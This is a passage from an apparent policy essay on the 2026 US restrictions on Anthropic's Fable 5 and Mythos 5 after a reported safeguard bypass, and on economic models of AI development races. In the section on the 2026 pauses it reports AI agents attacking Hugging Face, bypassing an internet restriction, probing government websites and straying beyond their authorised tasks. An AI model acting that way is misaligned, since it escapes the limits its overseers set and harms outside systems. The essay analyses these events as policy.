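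An interagency review would have mattered because other agencies were then trying to give defenders access to advanced models. Ten days after the President told agencies to help with this, the Commerce Department made Mythos 5 unavailable to all defenders.

### Return by letter, and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Fable 5 stayed offline.

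A letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A licensing authority would describe its work this way, although an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

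Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The change therefore made the public model less useful as well as less risky. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the public had to go without the model while Anthropic built new ones.

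On 26 June, the day of the letter about Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says the government approved these partners, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit the model to vetted partners. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

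In this case, the government only had to ask. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models offline. The request put pressure on OpenAI whether or not either side mentioned export controls.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the document in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Before the agencies finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had already noted doubts about the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the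 framework was truly voluntary.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, and limited the full hacking features to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had divided one model into a restricted and a general version, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Outsiders don't know what the government's framework requires, so they cannot tell whether it influenced the terms of Astra's release.

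### Compared with an emergency use authorisation

The June and July releases had some features of an emergency use authorisation (EUA), but few of these were public or fixed in advance.

| | EUA for a medicine | Fable 5, blocked 12 June and cleared 30 June | GPT-5.6, limited from 26 June to 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declaration by the HHS Secretary on one of four legal grounds | Report of a way round the safeguards | Government request |
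| Stated test | Four tests in the statute, including benefits against risks | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion for the block; none published for the return | None published |
| Published reasons | Yes | None at first; the press obtained the letter | No detailed official reasons known |
| Conditions | Set out in the authorisation letter | New classifier and promises of cooperation, described by Anthropic | About 20 approved partners and CAISI testing |
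| Expiry | End of the declaration, or revocation | None; "until further notice" | None known |
| Appeal | Little scope for court review | Licence application, with no published criteria for this case | None known; formally voluntary |

An EUA permits something that the law otherwise forbids. Fable 5 was already lawful to sell, so the letter of 12 June resembled a revocation, although there was no earlier authorisation to revoke. The letter of 26 June about Mythos 5 looked more like an EUA because it allowed named users to have a named product, and the government could withdraw that permission at any time.

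The most important missing part is a test that weighs benefit against risk, as the FDA's does. A test of whether the risk of diversion is "unacceptable" covers only risk, so officials could apply it correctly without considering how many flaws defenders would leave unrepaired while Mythos 5 was offline. Approved American organisations lost the model for about two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer.

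The letter also had no expiry date, though the restrictions did not last long. Anthropic and the government held intense talks every day, and customers were complaining. A smaller developer might not have received such attention, and its model could have stayed offline for months. If the letter had expired after 14 days unless the government gave reasons for renewing it, even a company without influence would have had a date to plan for.

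Appeal options are not much better in medicine, since courts can do little about an EUA decision. But the FDA's criteria are public and it has to explain each authorisation, so doctors, journalists and members of Congress can dispute its judgement. Because Lutnick had not made his criteria public, Congress could only ask him what they were.

The American arrangements had one advantage over an EUA, the speed with which the government could block or clear a model. The government blocked Fable 5 within three days of its release and cleared it 18 days later. Those 18 days are about 4% to 6% of a commercial life of 10 to 15 months. A formal procedure with notice and hearings could easily have taken longer, though the FDA's emergency decisions show that written tests don't have to be slow.

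### Licensing without rules

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that the government had in effect created a licensing regime, although it rejected licensing in principle. Officials had shown that they could force a model off the market whenever they thought it too dangerous, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Transformer called this the worst version of licensing because the decision came after release, when customers already depended on the model. It supports government oversight in general and says that private companies should not decide alone which risks society has to bear, but it objects to this method.

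In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described the unpublished framework as de facto licensing. Nobody outside knew which models it covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether a developer in the framework could still share its model with other governments. Such sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its release and could have found problems that American testers missed.

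The framework is voluntary, but in practice a request under it differs little from a requirement, except that a requirement would come with a legal test. After June, developers knew that declining could lead to a letter from the government on a Friday evening. In the framework's defence, the executive order says that it authorises no licensing, and the government used an existing power once, briefly, against a specific threat.

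Critics also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The two were already in court because the government had moved to put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* describes that dispute. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the suspicion, since OpenAI was not in the same conflict, but they don't settle it, because OpenAI lost no product that customers were already using. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

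The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the main danger is the government's new power to switch off an American model each time someone reports a flaw. All software has flaws, and competitors are among the people who find them. Amazon probably had no competitive motive for its report, since it invests in Anthropic and sells access to the company's models, but a regulator that acts on the first alarming report gives rivals a reason to submit more.

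### Secrecy and large developers

A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework, while its preview had largely left out developers of open-source models.

A company that knows the threshold can test its model against it during training, prepare the right documents and plan its launch around the review. Otherwise, it may not find out that its model is covered until officials call, and investors would have trouble judging whether the company will be allowed to sell its product. Open-weight developers have the most at stake because they can't respond to a letter by switching their model off, so they need to know the rules before they publish.

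The government has a sound reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure hacking ability. Some tasks may also reveal weaknesses in government systems. The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the review procedure, including who decides, how long a review lasts, which abilities it measures, what happens after a bad result and how a developer can challenge it.

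### Time to protect systems

According to Transformer, an official explaining the Fable 5 order to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which could take a few weeks. This reason had little to do with missing evidence about the model. Several of the executive order's deadlines for improving federal cyber defences fell on 2 July, two days after the restrictions ended.

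This is a different reason for delay from the one in the hospital example, where waiting revealed whether the model was bad. Here, waiting would reduce the harm that a bad model could do. With the same invented numbers and a release that nobody can undo, releasing at once prevents an expected 72 days of hospital closure over 24 months. Waiting a month without improving anything reduces this to 69. If hospitals patched enough flaws during that month to halve a bad model's harm, from 60 days of closure a month to 30, the expected total would be

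(0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) × 23 = 138

The delay would be worthwhile even if patching reduced the harm by only a little over 2%. This estimate somewhat overstates the case for waiting, because patching would also leave fewer flaws for a good model to find. Still, a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it to patch flaws.

Defenders can make the best use of the time for repairs if they have the model. The executive order accordingly provides for early access for selected partners and a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm the flaws they find and distribute patches. The order of 12 June instead withheld Mythos 5 from defenders during the weeks that officials wanted for repairs. The letter of 26 June partly corrected this. It would have been better to let vetted partners keep Mythos 5 throughout and suspend only the public version. Export rules made this difficult, since a partner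 with foreign staff also needed a licence, but Lutnick's later letter shows that he could exempt such staff.

The choice of partners also determines who gets protection. On 30 June, the approved American organisations had their access back, but Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting. A hospital in Canada runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, and criminals who can't attack one may attack the other. Shared patches reduce this problem for common software, but they don't help with flaws in how a particular hospital has set up its network.

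Giving defenders early access is risky because each added partner increases the chance that the model or a discovered flaw will leak. This risk justifies limiting the number of partners at first. It would justify withholding the model from everyone only if attackers had no comparable tools, and Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that they already had such tools for minor flaws.

### What the developers wanted

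Anthropic complied with the order but disputed its basis. It wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product that, by its own account, reached hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if the government applied this standard to every company, almost no new frontier model could be released, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. This argument is persuasive as long as the bypass is minor. But without some measure of how serious a bypass is, the same argument could be used to justify releasing a model whose safeguards are known to be breakable, however dangerous the abilities they restrict.

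The company proposed one on 30 June, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can others find or obtain it?

Going by Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on both questions, on the first because other models could do the same. Officials had no stated test in June, and the proposal could give them part of one. But it would measure only risk, and the companies that drafted it sell the models that would be scored. A government body would have to set the score at which it acts and check the scoring itself.

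Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would gain from such a law, which would bind its rivals and protect it from another sudden letter. The proposal is still sensible, because a company rarely asks for a power that the government could use against its own main product.

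In the settlement, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of Anthropic's computing power for government research. Most of this would help any regulator. But the government obtained these promises in private, just after taking Anthropic's best products offline, and other developers do not have to match them.

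OpenAI said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios. A large company can manage a 13-day wait with 20 partners for one model, but several releases a year, each involving negotiations over names on a list, would require more staff on both sides and a standard procedure.

### The position in December 2026

The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and there is no sign that it has since. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued for information about what the watchdog calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

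Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the Fable 5 order in a federal court in Washington less than two weeks after it took effect. Legion's developers work from Canada and immediately lost access to the model. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's chief executive asking what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, but the government withdrew it a week later and can now argue that nothing is left to decide. No ruling appears to have followed. If the court agrees with that argument, the question of whether the order was lawful will stay open until the government issues another one.

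In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The bill would make developers of frontier models disclose details of their models, plan for severe risks, tell the government about safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license these organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

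This would replace an improvised power with a statutory one, but with a much higher threshold, which the bypass in Amazon's report would probably not have met. The higher threshold protects companies from another order like the one in June, but it may also make the power useless when it is most needed. By the time a catastrophe is imminent, a developer may already have published the weights or thieves may have copied them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. A middle course would be to allow a short suspension on weaker evidence and end it unless the government proves its case.

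Other bills differ in when the government could act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. This would make withdrawal possible, but the bill does not specify when it should happen. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a proposed permanent ban on developing and deploying "superintelligence", with no provisional stage.

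The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, comes closest to requiring approval before release. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to submit these models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

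None of these bills is likely to become law this year. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), safety rules for frontier models have support in both parties, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. In September, Trump, who could veto a bill, dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation.

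If Congress made release conditional on federal testing, the United States would have a general rule for frontier models, and an emergency authorisation could be an exception to it. An official would then need the power to grant the hospitals' request for the flaw-finding model, and legislators would have to decide whether that official works for the department that runs the tests, the one that protects hospitals or the one that controls exports.

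## How competition affects the decision to release

As long as American law leaves the release of a frontier model to its developer, the developer has to think about its rivals as well as its own model. Suppose two developers have each built a flaw-finding model for hospitals, and each needs three more months to finish its safety tests. The hospitals' contracts are worth $100 million in total. If both developers release at the same time, each wins half. If only one releases early, it wins $80 million, because hospitals rarely switch suppliers. Each early release also costs both developers an expected $15 million, since an accident would make hospitals distrust all such models. With these invented figures, the developers can expect the following profits, in millions of dollars:

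| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 65 |
| A releases early | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Developer A earns more by releasing early, whatever B does. It earns 65 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 5 if B releases early. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both release early and earn 20 each, although each would earn 50 if both waited.

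Releasing early is the better choice for a developer because it brings in $30 million of contracts and costs the developer $15 million. The cost of the rival's early release does not affect the choice, because the developer bears it either way. Waiting would become the better choice if courts made developers pay for accidents and this raised the $15 million cost above $30 million, or if the first to release won only $60 million of contracts. The table includes harm to patients only where it costs the developers money.

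Competition puts less pressure on providers to release AI systems early when the law regulates those systems by use. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, no company may sell hiring software there without a conformity assessment, so a careful provider does not lose customers to one that skips it. An emergency exception for a single company would restore some of that pressure, because that company would get a head start. An authority could avoid this by offering the same terms to every provider with comparable evidence. Developers of frontier models usually have no such common rule, and economists have studied how they might race.

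### A race with a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses once how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the team's care, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also differ in "enmity", *e*. At *e* = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

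Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can overtake it by taking slightly less care than *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leading team can choose a level of care of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without tempting the other team to overtake. Two equally skilled teams therefore take no care. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% under full enmity (e = 1) and 40% if enmity is 0.5.

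Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill. The second finding depends on each team choosing only once. A team can use what it knows to take only as much care as it can while still winning, but it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In later models, firms can respond to each other, and observing a rival usually makes restraint easier.

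### Stopping when a rival is hard to observe

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard.

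In one model, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every further step by the firm in front may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Steps by the firm behind add no risk, and the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, at the latest when the risk of disaster from another step is at least as large as the percentage gain in profit from taking it while the rival stands still. For example, suppose another month of development raises a firm's profit by 3% if it has no competitor and by 4% if a competitor is level with it. The monthly risk starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A monopolist would stop after 30 months, with a total risk of about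 36%. Two competitors would stop after 30 to 40 months, with a total risk of up to 55%.

In this model, a firm can stop because it knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone. This reasoning fails if firms are very slow to detect a stop, and there are then outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When detection is faster, both firms stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they go somewhat too far. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in detecting a stop.

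The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. In that middle range, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

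### Races that danger can slow

In that model, the disaster comes from building the technology, and development cannot resume after a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Each firm can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

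Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%. Safety improves half as fast as a firm can develop. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 × (40% − 30%) = 5% a year. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 40% = 20% a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, these two numbers divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

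| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. Faster progress in safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing more likely. But even in the high-risk region, firms that start far ahead of safety may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

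Rivals may also not know about a firm's unreleased models, so a firm that promises to pace can race and build a lead before anyone notices. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 15% and a risk of 6% a year, pacing is stable only if rivals discover a new model within about eight months of its development. At a risk of 10%, they have more than three years. Delaying a release to finish safety tests can therefore make pacing less stable, since rivals may not learn how capable the model is until it is released. A developer could avoid this by telling rivals or a regulator about the model's abilities while testing continues.

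In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the first wins almost everything. A disaster would hit both players whoever caused it, so each player counts the same harm whether they deploy or wait, and it cancels out of the decision. The size of the disaster therefore deters neither player. A larger disaster also widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect a loss.

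The two results differ because waiting has a different effect in each model. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does not reduce the danger. In the September model, only the leader's technology creates danger, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least until the other catches up. Restraint should therefore reduce the danger more when it comes from the leading developer. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize, which match the two changes that made waiting better in the opening example.

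### How much competition speeds development

The models so far show the direction of competition's effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate its size. His earlier paper on risk ceilings took a rival's lead as given, but in this model three laboratories choose how fast to move from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint profit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

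Another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept the delay if it reduces the hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory accepts it only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than *r* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the catastrophes it may cause. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With Gan's values the threshold is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

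The contest explains most of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, partly because of how Gan chose κ. He assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research on new capabilities, then set κ at the value that would make them do so. This attributed to the contest whatever the other forces could not explain. The 75% risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If that risk is 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the difference, on average over the two orders in which he removes the forces, compared with 65% in the main case. The common rule is also extreme, as it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If it could delay progress by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

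In the model, if only one of the three laboratories slows to the speed set by the common rule, the others cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three. If every laboratory must instead raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, they race faster in response, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

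### Simulated races with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

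Participants earned points worth two pence each. Each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

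These rules give each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round game with the 60% maximum, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect about 103 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 points.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time with the 10% maximum, 55.8% with the 60% maximum and 56.4% with the 90% maximum. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but neither prediction held. The 10% group was added later and had a different mix of countries, so its higher rate is weak evidence that a low risk makes people careless.

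The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This estimate was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them reckless.

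In August 2026 a team that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%).

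Such choices probably do not reflect any reasoning about the race. When Pham and colleagues questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game, it stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. This model was not one of the seven they compared with people, but its answers show that a model can make plausible moves without reliably working out the state of the race or the payoffs.

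We can't estimate from either study how often a company would cut its safety tests. The participants were playing a short game for a few pounds, whereas a company has a board, lawyers, regulators and customers who remember its past conduct. An Unsafe choice in the game could also ruin only the player who made it, while the main reason for regulating AI is the risk to others. The experiments are more useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies. If developers behave like the participants, we would expect that when one visibly takes a shortcut, others will follow.

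### Competitor clauses

Three leading developers take their rivals' conduct into account in their safety frameworks. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so this wording may change.

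The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it does not require a rival to have released a dangerous system.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race modelled by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a team can take only as much care as its lead allows. If several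 developers that were roughly level followed such a rule, none would pause.

The developers reason that a safeguard protects the public less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Gan's estimate only partly supports this. One laboratory's restraint still achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, partly because the other laboratories also slowed down a little.

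A competitor clause works like an emergency exception, with a rival's conduct as the emergency. The developer decides whether the emergency exists, how far to loosen its safeguards and when to restore them. OpenAI's clause at least requires a public announcement, which lets outsiders dispute the decision. A better clause would also set an end date and let an outside body check the developer's claim about the rival.

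### Shortened tests and the pauses of 2026

There were signs of competitive pressure before these clauses came into use. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the launch. Tan also points to the safety researchers who left OpenAI that year, some of whom complained that launch dates took priority over safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

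Those reports concern older models, and in 2026 OpenAI repeatedly delayed training. After it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

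On 20 September an agent in training bypassed an internet restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

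Meta delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the delay shows that a company may hold back a product even when no common rule requires it.

These decisions are consistent with the race models. In the opening example, a developer waits if releasing early would harm it more than being first would benefit it. A model that leaves its authorised scope can attack a customer's systems or prompt an investigation, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI knew this could happen. The danger was also unusually visible because OpenAI's own tests and incidents had revealed it. A developer would have less reason to wait if the risk fell mainly on outsiders and was hard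 to trace back to the developer.

The pauses were also short by the standards of the models. Two weeks is about 1% of the 51-month gap in Gan's model between racing laboratories and those under a common rule. OpenAI chose when each pause began and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Still, the events count against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would fail to slow the race, because they slowed at least one leading developer for a time.

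### Whether a rival's release makes one's own less risky

A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because a rival has released something similar. Whether this is true depends on the kind of harm. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write a particular attack, a second model with the same ability helps them little. Anthropic used this argument when it said other models could produce the exploit code that had led the government to block Fable 5. Fudenberg and Koh make the strongest version of this assumption in their September model, in which only the leading firm's technology creates danger.

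Gan assumes instead that each laboratory's system adds a danger of its own, which is more realistic for systems that may get out of control. The existence of other companies' agents did not make OpenAI's less likely to attack Hugging Face. A new model can also add its own risk of misuse when the rival's safeguards are good. If each model on the market has an independent 10% chance that someone will find a way round all its safeguards within a year, the chance that at least one fails is 10% with one model, 19% with two and about 27% with three, so the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first.

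If the rival has published its model as open weights, or its safeguards have already failed, the second model adds little risk. OpenAI's clause covers roughly this case, because it applies only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards. Even then, one developer can relax its filters until they are only slightly stricter than a rival's, and the rival can cite this to relax its own. Each step looks small, but comparing every release with the safeguards in place a year earlier, instead of with the latest rival, would reveal the total change.

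The argument also has a consequence that developers rarely mention. A rival's release reduces the benefit of one's own as well as the risk. In the earlier worked example, a good hospital model prevented 10 days of closure a month, a bad one caused 60, and the chance of a bad one was 10%. Early release with perfect withdrawal was therefore worth 9 − 6 = 3 days a month. Suppose a rival's model is already preventing 8 of those 10 days and gives criminals half of the help that a bad model would. The new model then adds

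(0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 30) = −1.2 days a month

An early release that would have done good on its own can do harm when a rival model is already on the market. A regulator that discounts a new model's risk because of the rival's release should also ask how much the new model would add for hospitals that can already buy the other one.

### The argument from China

American companies and officials often argue that restraint would give China the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters said the ban was necessary to win the AI race. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: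 that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a great deal, and that moving faster makes a country more secure.

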